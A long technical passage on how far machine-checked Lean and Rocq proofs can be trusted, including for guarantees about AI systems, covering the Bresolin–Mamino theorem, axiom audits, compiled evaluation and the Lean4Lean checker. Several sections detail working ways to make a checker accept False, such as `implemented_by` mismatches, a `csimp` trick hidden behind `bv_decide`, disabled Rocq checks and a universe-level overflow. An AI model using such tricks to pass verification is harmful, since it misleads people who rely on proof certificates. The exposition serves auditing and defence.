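The earlier argument fails for "this program halts" because a counterexample is a run that never ends. If the program is still running after a million steps, this does not contradict the theorem, because the program could stop later. The same holds for "the program halts on every input". Consistency therefore does not guarantee that a program with a machine-checked termination proof terminates.

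The missing assumption is only that Lean proves no false statement of the form "this program halts on this input". Suppose Lean proved that a program halts on every input, but the program ran forever on 57. Applying the theorem to 57 would then prove a false statement of this form, which the assumption rules out. An explicit time bound makes this assumption unnecessary. If "the program halts within 1,000 steps on every input" is false, running the program for 1,000 steps on a bad input refutes it, so consistency is again enough.

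### Lean and set theory prove the same arithmetic

Bresolin and Mamino's main theorem concerns second-order arithmetic and covers halting claims and much more. Second-order arithmetic is a language with two kinds of variable, one for natural numbers and one for sets of natural numbers. Its formulas use zero, successor, addition, multiplication, membership of a number in a set, the usual logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists" for both kinds of variable. A sentence is a formula in which every variable is bound by a quantifier.

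The language can also describe real numbers and continuous functions by encoding them as sets of natural numbers. For example, a set can encode a real number by listing the rationals below it, and a continuous function by listing its values at rational points. *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016) traces the observation that large parts of mathematics fit into fragments of second-order arithmetic back to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

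Let φ be a sentence of this language. Its translation into set theory, φ_Z, uses the standard encoding of numbers as sets, in which 0 is the empty set and each number is the set of all smaller numbers. Set variables range over the subsets of ω, the set of all these numbers. The translation into Lean, φ_C, uses the inductive type `Nat` for numbers and `Set Nat` for sets of numbers. As Bresolin and Mamino remark, it involves little more than copying the formula. The theorem is then:

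**Lean's theory proves φ_C exactly when ZFC∞ proves φ_Z.**

The choice of translation matters. One can construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) inside Lean, and the "natural numbers" of that model include one that encodes a contradiction in ZFC. A theorem about them need not hold for ordinary numbers. `Nat` does not have this defect, and it is what Lean users mean by a natural number.

**From set theory to Lean.** A proof of φ_Z in ZFC∞ uses finitely many axioms, so it needs only a finite number n of inaccessibles. Werner's trees, described in the previous section, form a model of ZFC with n inaccessibles inside Lean, so Lean proves that φ_Z holds for the trees. To transfer this result to `Nat`, Bresolin and Mamino define two relations. One pairs each element of `Nat` with the trees that represent the same number, and the other pairs each element of `Set Nat` with the trees that represent the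 same set. Up to the equality of trees, both relations are bijections, and the first respects the arithmetic operations. An induction on the structure of formulas then shows that φ_Z holds for the trees if and only if φ_C holds.

**From Lean to set theory.** This direction uses the soundness theorem and the match between `Nat` and the ordinary natural numbers from the previous section. If Lean proves φ_C, then ZFC with enough inaccessibles proves that φ_C denotes {•}, and therefore proves φ_Z.

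Bresolin and Mamino formalized the step from trees to `Nat` in Lean, which is the new part of the direction from set theory to Lean. This direction shows that Lean is strong enough to prove what set theory proves. But the reader of a certificate needs the direction from Lean to set theory, which exists only on paper. It depends on Carneiro's model, and therefore on the argument about universes in which he later found a gap. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalizing the model in Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory. This would make it possible to translate Lean proofs automatically into set-theoretic ones and check them in Isabelle/ZF, but Bresolin and Mamino leave open whether this would be practical.

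The "exactly when" claim is true only if ZFC∞ has a separate axiom for each n, as in the previous section. The logician James Hanson makes the same point about equiconsistency in *Singular homology and universes* (Gouëzel, 2025), a discussion among Lean users.

### The twin-prime example

Bresolin and Mamino illustrate the theorem with a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of the following statement:

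`∀ a : Nat, ∃ b : Nat, ∀ c d : Nat, ¬((c+2)*(d+2) = a+b) ∧ ¬((c+2)*(d+2) = a+b+2)`

The factors c + 2 and d + 2 can be any whole numbers from 2 upwards. The formula therefore means that for every a there is a b such that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 is a product of two such factors. If a is at least 2, a + b and a + b + 2 are both prime. This is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

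Even with a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, knowing that Lean is consistent would not be enough for the mathematician to conclude that the conjecture is true. The conjecture holds exactly when a program that searches for the next pair of twin primes above its input halts on every input. If there were only finitely many pairs, no calculation could demonstrate it. By the theorem, however, the Lean proof guarantees that ZFC∞ proves the conjecture in its usual set-theoretic form. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of ZFC∞ as true must then accept the conjecture.

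The theorem does not cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. Such a function need not be continuous, and no set of natural numbers can encode an arbitrary one. This limit does not affect statements about a specific function, so the theorem can cover statements about a given network.

This limit probably reflects the choice of language more than a difference between the theories. Rute (2025), in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, had informally sketched the same argument for statements about numbers. In the replies, Hanson expects it to extend to statements about arbitrary functions on the reals and well beyond, as long as both theories define the structure uniquely up to isomorphism. He makes an exception for statements that mention Lean's choice operator. Lean's axioms don't determine which element the operator picks, so a statement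 about that element has no counterpart in set theory unless one adds the operator as a parameter. Proofs may use choice freely. But some library definitions use the operator to supply dummy values, such as the limit of a sequence that has none, as Mirek Olšák points out in the same discussion. An author can therefore bring the operator into a statement without noticing.

### What the assistant cannot prove about itself

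By the theorem, every statement about numbers that Lean proves is true if ZFC∞ proves no false statement about numbers. Assuming that ZFC∞ is consistent is again not enough. If ZFC∞ is consistent, then so is ZFC∞ + ¬Con(ZFC∞), even though it proves the false statement ¬Con(ZFC∞).

The usual reason for the assumption is that the axioms describe sets that exist. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) cites Penelope Maddy's survey of arguments for and against new axioms and concludes that, among those beyond ZFC, the existence of inaccessibles seems to have the most support. Gödel supported it. Bauer (2011) writes in *Inconsistency of Inaccessibility* that users of proof assistants with type universes already rely on inaccessibles routinely. Long use without trouble is better evidence that the axioms are consistent than that they are true. A contradiction might well have been found by now, but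 a false claim that a program halts could have gone unnoticed, because no calculation exposes it.

Lean cannot prove that every arithmetic statement it proves is true. That claim implies that Lean is consistent, since an inconsistent Lean would prove 0 = 1, which is false. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and has mechanically checkable proofs cannot prove its own consistency, and Lean's theory meets these conditions. A proof would be worthless as evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

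Lean can prove weaker statements of this kind. A contributor to the discussion of *Singular homology and universes* notes that, for any given n, a consistent theory can prove that it has no proof of False of length at most n, by checking every candidate. Each n takes a new and longer proof, and no finite proof covers them all. Lean can also prove that its fragments with a fixed number of universes are consistent. According to Carneiro, ZFC with eight inaccessibles proves that Lean restricted to eight universes is consistent. This is a statement about numbers, so by Bresolin and Mamino's theorem full Lean proves it too, and the same goes for any other number of universes. Every Lean proof belongs to one of these fragments. But the proof that a fragment is consistent needs universes from outside it, so it gives no reassurance to a reader who doubts the whole hierarchy.

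### How much set theory a given proof needs

A single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it may not need all of ZFC∞. Rute (2024) asked other Lean users about this in *Theory of Lean with n universes*, and Carneiro answered that a theorem whose proof uses n universes holds in ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, though the count may be off by one. Here n must include every universe that occurs while the kernel checks the proof, even those that appear only when it tests definitional equality.

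A reader can't tell this number from the theorem's statement. Con(ZFC), which says that ZFC is consistent, is a statement about natural numbers of the simple form "every number passes this check". If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove Con(ZFC), but Lean can by using a higher universe. Similarly, Lean with 18 universes can express the consistency of ZFC with 20 inaccessibles but can't prove it.

Counting universes gives only a loose upper bound. In *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*, Hanson (2025) asked whether anyone had a way to extract tighter ones. In the discussion, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, recalls that a program Carneiro wrote for Lean 3 found the universe `Type 4` in the proof of a trivial fact about finite sets. He insists that Andrew Wiles's original proof used no inaccessible cardinals, and says his own version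 will use them because of the software.

To show that such a proof works in ZFC alone, one would replace the universes with smaller sets that ZFC can prove to exist. These sets lack some properties of a universe, so one must check that the proof never relies on those properties. Hanson proposes a sequence of sets in which a dependent function type may be one level higher than Lean's rules allow. He is not hopeful that existing proofs would still work with this change. Carneiro has been looking for a better substitute and wants to automate the check. The abstract for *Lean Meta-theory*, an Isaac Newton Institute talk, mentions the development of a tool for this purpose.

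Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem is no substitute for such a tool. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in Lean that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent. The proof uses two universes above `Prop` and takes the law of excluded middle as an explicit hypothesis. Lean's axiom list for the theorem is empty. Yet if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so no model constructed in ZF can justify even this small part of Lean.

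Logicians had expected Lean to be much weaker without choice. Its strength comes from one of the narrow exceptions to the rule against computing data from proofs. This exception lets a program recurse along a proof that the recursion ends. Carneiro uses it to build sets so large that either the trees themselves or one of the stages V(ρ) inside them satisfies all the axioms of ZF. He reports that Anthropic's Claude models proposed this recursion and wrote most of the Lean code. That is no reason to doubt the result, because the result is that Lean's rules allow a certain proof, and the kernel has checked one.

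Adding choice lets us bound Lean's strength from both sides. Carneiro cites results showing that Lean with n + 2 universes above `Prop` can model ZFC with n inaccessibles. Together with the upper bound, this places Lean with m universes between ZFC with m − 2 inaccessibles and ZFC with about m. Much less is known about the strength of Lean with features removed. In *Can ZFC model restricted Lean?* (Olšák, 2025), Olšák and Carneiro discuss a version without choice or inductive types. They suspect that ZFC can model it, but they do not prove it.

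### What typical claims about AI systems require

This table sorts some typical claims by what a reader must accept about Lean's theory to infer each claim's truth from its proof.

| Claim | What would refute it | What the reader must accept |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output is at least c for every rational input in a range | one input | Lean is consistent |
| The controller never enters an unsafe state | one finite run | Lean is consistent |
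| The planner halts within 1,000 steps on every input | one run of 1,000 steps | Lean is consistent |
| The planner halts on every input | no finite calculation | Lean proves no false halting claim |
| After n rounds of training, the error is at most 1/n, for every n ≥ 1 | one value of n | Lean is consistent |
| The error tends to zero as training continues | no finite calculation | Lean's theorems about numbers are true |
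| A learning guarantee holds for every probability distribution over real inputs | no finite calculation in general | Lean's theorems about numbers and sets of numbers are true |

The rows about training assume a fully specified procedure whose error after n rounds is a computable rational number. "Tends to zero" then means that the error eventually stays below any given tolerance. A later rise in the error doesn't refute this, no matter how many rounds have passed. An explicit rate, such as an error of at most 1/n after n rounds, can be refuted at any round and is more useful to an engineer.

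Probabilistic guarantees appear in several rows because they can have different logical forms. If a system draws its random inputs from a finite list with rational probabilities, the chance of failure is a finite sum, and a bound on it can be checked by calculation. A distribution over the real numbers is determined by the probabilities it gives to intervals with rational endpoints, so a set of natural numbers can encode it. A guarantee for every such distribution is therefore a sentence of second-order arithmetic, as long as everything else in it can be encoded too. Bresolin and Mamino's theorem does not cover a guarantee for every function from reals to reals, including discontinuous ones. For such a guarantee, the reader has to rely on Carneiro's model directly and check that it interprets the statement in the ordinary way.

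## Auditing the axioms and the compiled computations

The soundness theorem covers proofs that use Lean's three standard axioms, because these hold in the model. But Lean lets anyone declare other axioms, and the kernel does not check whether they are true. Anyone who receives a certificate therefore has to check which axioms the proof uses.

### Listing what a theorem depends on

Suppose the theorem about the small network has the name `N_pos`. In Lean, the command `#print axioms N_pos` searches the proof, the lemmas it uses, the lemmas behind those and so on, and lists every axiom it finds. A typical result is:

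`'N_pos' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`

These are propositional extensionality, the axiom of choice and the quotient axiom. Even very simple theorems can depend on them. Lean's manual gives the example of `nextOdd`, a function that returns the first odd number at or above its input, where the proof that the result is odd uses all three.

An entry called `sorryAx` in the axiom list normally means that part of the proof is missing. Users write `sorry` to postpone a proof, and Lean fills the gap with `sorryAx`, an axiom that supplies an element of any type, including False. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor still shows blue tick marks if the gap is in a lemma on which the theorem depends, so checking the ticks does not replace checking the axiom list. Some tools also use `sorry` on purpose. In *ofReduceBool and all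 that* (Carneiro, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Shreyas Srinivas complains that the verification tool Veil by default inserts theorems checked by an outside solver with `sorry` in place of a proof. In a large project, these theorems are hard to distinguish from unfinished proofs.

Rocq's equivalent command is `Print Assumptions`. If an author ends an unfinished proof with `Admitted`, the lemma becomes an axiom and appears in the command's output with its statement. Rocq does not build in choice or the law of excluded middle, so these appear only if the author imports or declares them. Built-in floating-point operations are axioms too. Rocq's documentation cites `mul_spec`, which asserts that built-in multiplication agrees with a multiplication defined inside Rocq. A theorem about a network in floating-point arithmetic can therefore have a long list of axioms without anything being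 wrong.

Neither command tests whether the kernel checked the proof. Lean's debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` skips the kernel's check without adding an axiom. Detecting a skipped check requires running a checker again.

### Axioms that an author adds

To extend the soundness proof to an added axiom, one has to give the axiom a value in the model. If it is a proposition that holds in the model, the value is •, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. If it is false in the model, its set is empty, and the soundness theorem no longer applies. Two axioms about ReLU show how small the difference can be:

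`axiom relu_nonneg : ∀ z : ℚ, 0 ≤ ReLU z`

`axiom relu_pos : ∀ z : ℚ, 0 < ReLU z`

The axiom `relu_nonneg` is harmless. It holds in the model because max(0, z) is never negative, so the author has only skipped an easy proof. But `relu_pos` is inconsistent. ReLU(−1) computes to 0, so the axiom gives 0 < 0, from which False follows in Lean. A proof that N(1) is positive can therefore use `relu_pos`, but so can a proof that N(1) is negative.

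Lean's list shows only the names of the axioms, so the reader has to look up what each added axiom asserts and decide whether it is true. A false axiom can be consistent, so the lack of a known contradiction doesn't show that an axiom is true. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then ¬Con(ZFC) is false but consistent with ZFC.

An author might use an axiom to import a result from a neural-network verifier, an automatic tool that tries to prove bounds on a network's outputs over a set of inputs. The trusted base then includes the verifier and whatever program translated its result into Lean. It is better to make the imported bound a hypothesis of the theorem. The logical content is the same, but readers will see the assumption in the theorem's statement.

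### Proofs by calculation

Lean can prove some claims by calculation alone. To prove 2 + 2 ≠ 5, for example, the tactic `decide` looks for a decision procedure, which is a function that returns a proof of either the claim or its negation, and evaluates it. If the function returns a proof of the claim, Lean uses that proof. By default, the elaborator evaluates the function and the kernel repeats the evaluation. With `decide +kernel`, only the kernel evaluates it.

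Larger calculations use the same idea, in a technique known as computational reflection. An author writes a program `check`, proves once that `check k = true` implies the desired property of k, and lets the kernel compute the value of `check k`. The proof term stays short because the kernel accepts a proof of `true = true` as a proof of `check k = true` once the left side has computed to `true`. Melquiond bases this technique on the conversion rule in the slides *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*.

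The kernel computes slowly because it works by rewriting terms. Carneiro counts 15 built-in functions on natural numbers, including addition, multiplication and division, that the kernel evaluates directly on numerals, but it evaluates everything else step by step. Recursion that needs a separate termination argument is a particular problem, because the kernel may have to reduce the termination proof as well. Shubakur Mitra raised both difficulties in *Proofs by computation* (Mitra, 2025) and asked for a tactic that would run compiled code and build a kernel proof along the way.

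Lean's fast alternative is `decide +native`, also known as `native_decide`. It compiles the decision procedure and runs it. If the answer is `true`, Lean adds that result as an axiom.

### What compiled evaluation adds to the trusted base

A proof that uses `decide +native` depends on the compiler and the runtime, which manages memory and handles large numbers while the program runs. It also depends on annotations that make the compiler replace a definition with other code. `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, and `extern` substitutes foreign code, usually written in C. The kernel uses the original definition and ignores both annotations.

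Suppose a programmer tries to speed up the network and forgets the clamp at zero:

`def reluFast (z : ℚ) : ℚ := z`

`@[implemented_by reluFast] def ReLU (z : ℚ) : ℚ := max 0 z`

The kernel computes ReLU(−1) = 0, but compiled code returns −1. So `decide +kernel` proves `ReLU (-1) = 0`, `decide +native` proves `ReLU (-1) = -1`, and together these prove 0 = −1. The programmer wrote no axiom, and the compiler worked correctly. Tests on inputs between 1/2 and 3/2 would not reveal the mistake, because both units receive non-negative numbers for those inputs.

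Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design" because the annotations let a user make the compiler run something different from what the kernel reasons about. Even a compiler proved correct would not fix this. His checker does not support compiled evaluation, and he notes that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, avoids it completely.

Up to version 4.28, Lean also kept poor records of compiled evaluation. The kernel called the compiled code, and every theorem that relied on it showed the same general axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. In the 2025 discussion, Carneiro posted a proof of False that exploited this. He defined a constant as `false` and used a third annotation, `csimp`, to make the compiler replace it with `true`. The annotation applied only within one section of the file, so it left no trace afterwards. He also redefined the tactic `bv_decide`,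 which legitimately uses compiled code, so that it inserted his false proof. The axiom list was the same as for a genuine use of `bv_decide`.

Since version 4.29.0, each compiled calculation gets an axiom of its own. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, his announcement of the change, shows the new entry for a test theorem called `bv_axiomCheck`:

`bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`

The axiom's name identifies the theorem and tactic that produced it, and a user can click through to where the tactic ran. More importantly, the theorem now depends on one specific equation, such as `prog = true`, instead of a general assumption about compiled code. If the equation is true in the model, the soundness theorem covers the proof, even if the compiler has faults elsewhere. The new scheme would also make Carneiro's trick easier to expose, because the axiom would state that his constant equals `true`,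 and the kernel could refute this by unfolding the definition. The kernel may be too slow to check a long calculation this way, but a reader can rerun the calculation on a separate implementation.

### Rocq's evaluators and safety switches

Rocq has three main ways to evaluate a term. Its standard conversion algorithm rewrites terms much as Lean's kernel does, `vm_compute` translates them into bytecode for a virtual machine, and `native_compute` compiles them to machine code. Rocq treats all three as ways to decide definitional equality, so `Print Assumptions` does not show whether a proof used either of the faster two. These two evaluators belong to the trusted base, and both have had critical bugs. Neither has a counterpart to Lean's `implemented_by`, so users cannot substitute their own code. According to Rocq's documentation, the fast evaluators use the processor's own floating-point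 operations and assume that they follow IEEE 754.

The three evaluators can agree on a wrong result, so their agreement is limited evidence that a computation is correct. A Rocq forum thread, *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine but also triggers on other conversion machines*, gives an example from an old version, the product of 2^32 and 2^31. Rocq stores the result as two 63-bit words. Since the product is 2^63, the upper word should be 1, but all three evaluators returned 2.

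Rocq also lets users switch off parts of the kernel's check. Simon Boulier (2019), in *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*, added commands for three of them. `Unset Guard Checking` turns off the termination test for recursive functions. `Unset Positivity Checking` turns off the test that excludes inductive types like Carneiro's type T. `Unset Universe Checking` allows a universe to contain itself, which leads to Girard's paradox. With the termination test off, Rocq accepts this definition:

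`Fixpoint loop {A : Type} (n : nat) {struct n} : A := loop n.`

The function is declared to return an element of any type A, but it only calls itself. When A is False, `loop 0` is a proof of False.

An author can switch a check off for one definition and then back on. `Print Typing Flags` would miss this because it reports only the current settings, but `Print Assumptions` reports any definition behind the theorem that Rocq accepted with a check off. Running Rocq's separate checker is not enough, because its source code, in OCaml's *package rocq-runtime*, lets a compiled file override the settings for these three checks, though not those for the fast evaluators. The checker can list the definitions that skipped a check, but someone has to request and read the list.

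### Checking the network on a grid

A grid check of the small network shows what each method costs. Divide the range from 1/2 to 3/2 into M equal steps, with grid points x = 1/2 + k/M for k from 0 to M. The network's two ReLU inputs are then k/M and (M − k)/M. Multiplying the claim N(x) > 0 by 2^30 · M turns it into a comparison of whole numbers, which suits the kernel's built-in arithmetic:

`def check (M k : Nat) : Bool := M * (2^30 - 1) < 2^30 * (k + (M - k))`

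The proof that this check implies N(x) > 0 at the grid point is short, and an author writes it once for all M and k.

M = 1000 may be enough to cover a list of test inputs, but covering the points in between requires a bound on how fast N can change. If x moves by some distance, each ReLU changes by at most that distance, so N changes by at most twice that distance. Every x in the range lies within 1/(2M) of a grid point, so N(x) is at least 2^-30 − 1/M. This lower bound is positive only if M is greater than 2^30, which requires more than a billion points.

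**Kernel reduction** handles the 1,001 points of the coarse grid easily and requires trust only in the kernel. If the kernel checked 10,000 points a second, an illustrative rate, the fine grid would take about 30 hours. The author would also have to split the range into blocks to keep the recursion shallow, since Carneiro finds that proofs by reflection are the most likely to hit a checker's depth limits.

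Compiled evaluation would finish in under two minutes at an assumed 10 million points a second. It adds one axiom, which is true if the compiler, the runtime and any replacement code worked correctly on this run. Checks written in floating-point numbers used to require compiled code, because the kernel had no definition of `Float` to compute with. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, `Float` is no longer opaque as of that release.

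**A certificate checked in the kernel** avoids the grid. An untrusted program looks for a reason the claim holds and passes it to a checker that the author has proved correct. For this network, the certificate can state that both units are active on the whole range, meaning that neither replaces its input with zero. The checker tests this only at the two endpoints, which is enough because each unit's input is a linear function of x. It then adds up the coefficients, as in the proof by hand, and gets the constant 2^-30. The kernel can do these few operations immediately, and the result covers every rational number in the range without any extra axiom.

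With two inputs instead of one, an equally fine grid would have more than 2^60 points, and the compiled check would run for over 3,000 years. Grids are therefore useful only for very few inputs or for coarse tests. Certificates scale better, but they can also grow large. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n patterns of active and inactive units, and in the worst case a certificate must cover many of them.

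When a certificate is too large for the kernel to check, the author may need compiled code, as with the tactic `bv_decide`. It turns a claim about fixed-width binary numbers into a Boolean circuit and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a formula. If the solver finds that no counterexample exists, it produces a certificate, which compiled Lean code checks. Kim Morrison explains in reply to Breitner that users need not trust the solver, but they do trust the code that checks its certificate. In the 2025 discussion, Carneiro suggested checking small certificates in the kernel. Henrik Böving answered that practical problems produce circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and that the kernel is too slow to handle the data structures they require.

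### The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Böving also defended `bv_decide` by arguing that it runs only a fixed body of code, so people can review every replacement that applies to it. The Lean Language Reference similarly says that honest tactics that make limited use of compiled code have a larger trusted base, but one that is "fixed and vetted". A case from September 2026 shows that Lean's own library can still contain a serious mismatch.

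Anthropic had announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, then presented a "proof" short enough for a screenshot, with Lean's blue tick marks beside it. The company had found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review.

The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the definition in Lean's logic returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The invalid proof applied the function to the text "a truly marvelous proof", using ordinary evaluation to prove that the result was empty and compiled evaluation to prove that it was the full text. Lean could then derive that an empty string equals a non-empty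 one, and could use that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem or any other statement.

Trail of Bits states that this was not a kernel soundness issue. The kernel evaluated the function according to its definition and correctly derived the theorem from the axioms it had, but one of those axioms was false and came from compiled code outside the kernel. This fits Robin Arnez's definition of a compiler bug in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) as whatever lets `native_decide` prove False under otherwise sound conditions.

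The axiom audit does reveal that the proof relies on an extra axiom. Trail of Bits ran the command on the theorem, `flt`, and it listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` after the three standard axioms.

A reader who accepts only the three standard axioms would reject the proof at once. The last entry would look much the same if the calculation had been correct, so a reader who routinely accepts compiled calculations would have to inspect the axiom and evaluate the string operation in the kernel to discover that the axiom is false.

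The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later, in time for version 4.34.0-rc1. A grid check written in good faith would have been very unlikely to trigger the fault, since it does not need to slice strings at enormous positions, and under the current scheme its axiom concerns only its own calculation. An automatic proof search is riskier because it may try any input that makes the proof succeed. For proofs found this way, it is safer to reject every axiom outside the standard three and require a certificate that the kernel can check.

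## Comparing the checker with the theory that was proved sound

The soundness theorem concerns rules on paper, but a program, the C++ kernel of Lean 4, decides whether Lean accepts a certificate. The kernel has features that Carneiro's 2019 thesis does not model, and like any program it may contain mistakes. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. The developers of Lean 4 rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which they extended to make it faster, and they introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

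### What Lean 4's kernel adds

The theorem about the small network already involves some of the additions, because it contains the number 2^30 and its rational numbers are structures. A structure is an element of a non-recursive type whose single constructor packs several fields together.

In the 2019 theory, 2^30 is more than a billion nested `succ` constructors. Lean 4's kernel abbreviates this term as a binary numeral and uses fast routines for addition, multiplication and other built-in functions. The routines are harmless as long as they agree with Lean's own definitions, and Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, tests this. When someone adds a definition called `Nat.add`, Lean4Lean checks that a + 0 equals a and that a + succ n equals succ (a + n). By induction, the definition then agrees with the fast routine on every pair of numerals. The C++ kernel skips this test. Carneiro calls the omission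 technically unsound, but an attacker could exploit it only by replacing Lean's most basic library file, a replacement Lean does not support.

Primitive projections, the built-in terms that extract a field from a structure (such as the denominator of a rational number), are also abbreviations. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) translates a large part of Lean's theory into another formal language, and shows that one can define each projection with the recursor and that all but one of the rules for projections then follow.

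The exception is eta for structures. By this rule, a structure s is definitionally equal to the structure rebuilt from its fields:

`s ≡ mk s.1 … s.n`

Users could always prove this equation by induction, but now the kernel applies it without a proof. The rule looks harmless in the set-theoretic model, where a rational number is a tuple (m, d, •, •) and taking it apart and reassembling it gives the same tuple. Carneiro also believes that the rule poses no soundness problem. But it complicates comparing terms. If a structure has no fields, the rule makes any two elements equal, even two variables that cannot be computed any further, so the kernel has to check the types of terms as well as compute with them.

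The remaining additions concern inductive types. A mutual declaration defines several types at once. In Carneiro's example, one constructor turns a proof that n is odd into a proof that n + 1 is even, and another turns a proof that n is even into a proof that n + 1 is odd. The recursor for "even" must handle "odd" too, because each proof that a positive number is even contains a proof that its predecessor is odd. A nested declaration uses the new type inside another type, such as a type `Tree` whose nodes each hold a list of trees.

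Lean 3 translated mutual and nested declarations into single inductive types before they reached the kernel, so the 2019 theory was enough. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed. For the trees, the kernel temporarily replaces `List Tree` with a new type, checks the resulting mutual declaration, and then puts `List Tree` back into the recursor. Extending the model to mutual types should be easy, since the step-by-step construction of trees can build several sets at once. Extending it to nested types also requires justifying the step that puts the original type back.

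Carneiro identifies nested inductive types and eta for structures as the changes that significantly affect the theory. Because of them, his 2019 soundness proof does not directly apply to Lean 4. He cites Sebastian Ullrich's 2023 doctoral thesis for some of the modifications.

In other respects, the kernel accepts less than the rules allow. No program that always stops can decide Lean's definitional equality, so the kernel uses an incomplete method. Blanqui and Vaishnav note that the equality it implements is not transitive. The kernel may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. It therefore rejects some valid proofs, but this incompleteness does not let a false theorem through.

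### Lean4Lean and its specification

Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. It follows the C++ kernel closely, down to the order of operations, so most of the bugs and oddities he found in one were also in the other. A proof about Lean4Lean is therefore indirect evidence about the C++ kernel.

To say what "correct" means, Carneiro first defined Lean's typing rules inside Lean. The definition has only six kinds of expression: variables, universes, named constants, applications, functions and dependent function types. It has a single relation,

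Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α

which means that e and e′ are definitionally equal terms of type α in the context Γ. "e has type α" is the special case e ≡ e : α. The thesis used two relations that refer to each other. Carneiro conjectures that the two versions are equivalent, but he has not proved it.

The kernel's expressions come in twelve kinds, so they have to be translated into the theory's expressions. The translation replaces each local definition with its value, writes numerals as repeated applications of `succ`, and drops annotations that have no logical meaning. Projections are the hardest case because writing one with the recursor requires the type of the structure, and the result is unique only up to definitional equality. An expression has a translation only if the result obeys the typing rules, so calling a kernel expression well typed means that it has a translation.

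The kernel's functions call one another in complicated ways, but Carneiro found that he could untangle them by treating four functions separately. Their specifications are as follows:

| Function | Task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| `inferType` | find the type of e | if it returns α, then e has type α |
| `isDefEqCore` | compare s and t | if s and t are well typed and it returns `true`, they are definitionally equal |
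| `whnf` | compute until the outermost form of e is visible | the result is definitionally equal to e |
| `whnfCore` | the same, without unfolding definitions | the same |

To check the theorem `N_pos` about the small network, the kernel calls `inferType` on the proof term and then compares the result with the statement. If both calls succeed, the guarantees and the conversion rule together imply that the term has the statement as its type. The guarantees do not cover failure, so if `isDefEqCore` returns `false`, the terms may still be equal.

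Because evaluating some Lean terms can go on forever, Lean4Lean limits the depth of nested calls among the four functions to 1,000, which is enough for all of Mathlib. The limit also makes it possible to prove that the functions meet their specifications, by induction on the number of nested calls left.

The checker is practical on large libraries. On one thread of an Intel i7 processor, it checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 58.79 minutes, compared with 44.54 minutes for the C++ kernel. For Lean's own code, the times were 44.61 and 37.01 seconds. Carneiro attributes the difference mainly to Lean's compiler and the way it represents data.

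### What is verified and what is missing

In an abstract for the TYPES 2025 conference, Carneiro wrote that proofs about the kernel functions had not properly begun. According to the conference proceedings, published in 2026, all four functions provably meet their specifications, except for the parts that deal with inductive types and projections.

Carneiro considers the most significant gap to be that no changes to the environment, the kernel's store of accepted declarations, are verified. Using the kernel requires `addDecl`, the function that adds declarations to the environment. For the small network, the verified part therefore covers whether a term proves `N_pos`, given the definitions of ℚ, ReLU and N, but not the steps by which the kernel accepted those definitions.

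Lean4Lean handles inductive types in practice, but Carneiro has not yet specified which recursors and equations a valid declaration may introduce. He calls this the largest remaining piece of theoretical work. The test that rejects paradoxical declarations, such as the type T with an element for each of its subsets, therefore still has no correctness proof.

### A failed proof and a false equation between universes

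Shortcuts in the code also need proofs, and one of them was wrong. After the kernel infers the type of a function, it simplifies results of the form `(fun x => c) a` to `c` if `c` does not mention `x`. To avoid searching `c` for `x`, the kernel uses a 64-bit summary stored with every expression. In this summary, 20 bits record how far the expression's unbound variables reach, with zero meaning that there are none.

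Carneiro tried to prove that this record is always right but could not, because a 20-bit field can only hold values up to about a million. Lean tested for overflow, but when it found one, it printed an error message and continued with the default value, zero. It therefore treated an expression whose count was too large for the field as if it had no unbound variables.

A variant of the fault affected universe levels, and Carneiro used it to construct an exploit. Let f(ℓ) = max(0, ℓ), which always equals ℓ. Applying f to a level variable u 2^24 times (about 17 million) gives an expression that still equals u, but the deep nesting causes an overflow, and the kernel treats the expression as free of variables. Substituting 0 or 1 for u then leaves the expression unchanged, when it should give 0 or 1 respectively. It follows that `Sort 0` equals `Sort 1`.

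A contradiction is then easy to derive. `Nat` belongs to `Sort 1`, so it would count as a proposition and its elements as proofs. Proof irrelevance would then make 0 equal to 1.

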